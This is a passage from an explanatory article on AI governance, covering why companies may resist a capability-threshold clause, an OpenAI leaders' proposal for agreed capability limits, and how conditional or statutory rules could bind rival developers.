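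Companies may also refuse to sign. The clause would delay their products, expose their records and give outsiders access to unfiltered models, while rivals that refused would face none of this. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can enforce a common threshold across companies, and see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 as possible routes.

On 30 November, OpenAI's two leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text,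 but that would be a distant proxy for hacking ability.

OpenAI also said that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". A developer with that concern could sign a clause that takes effect only when named rivals have signed too. This would not bind a company that wants no limits, so an agency that considers the risk serious enough would need a statute to bind it.
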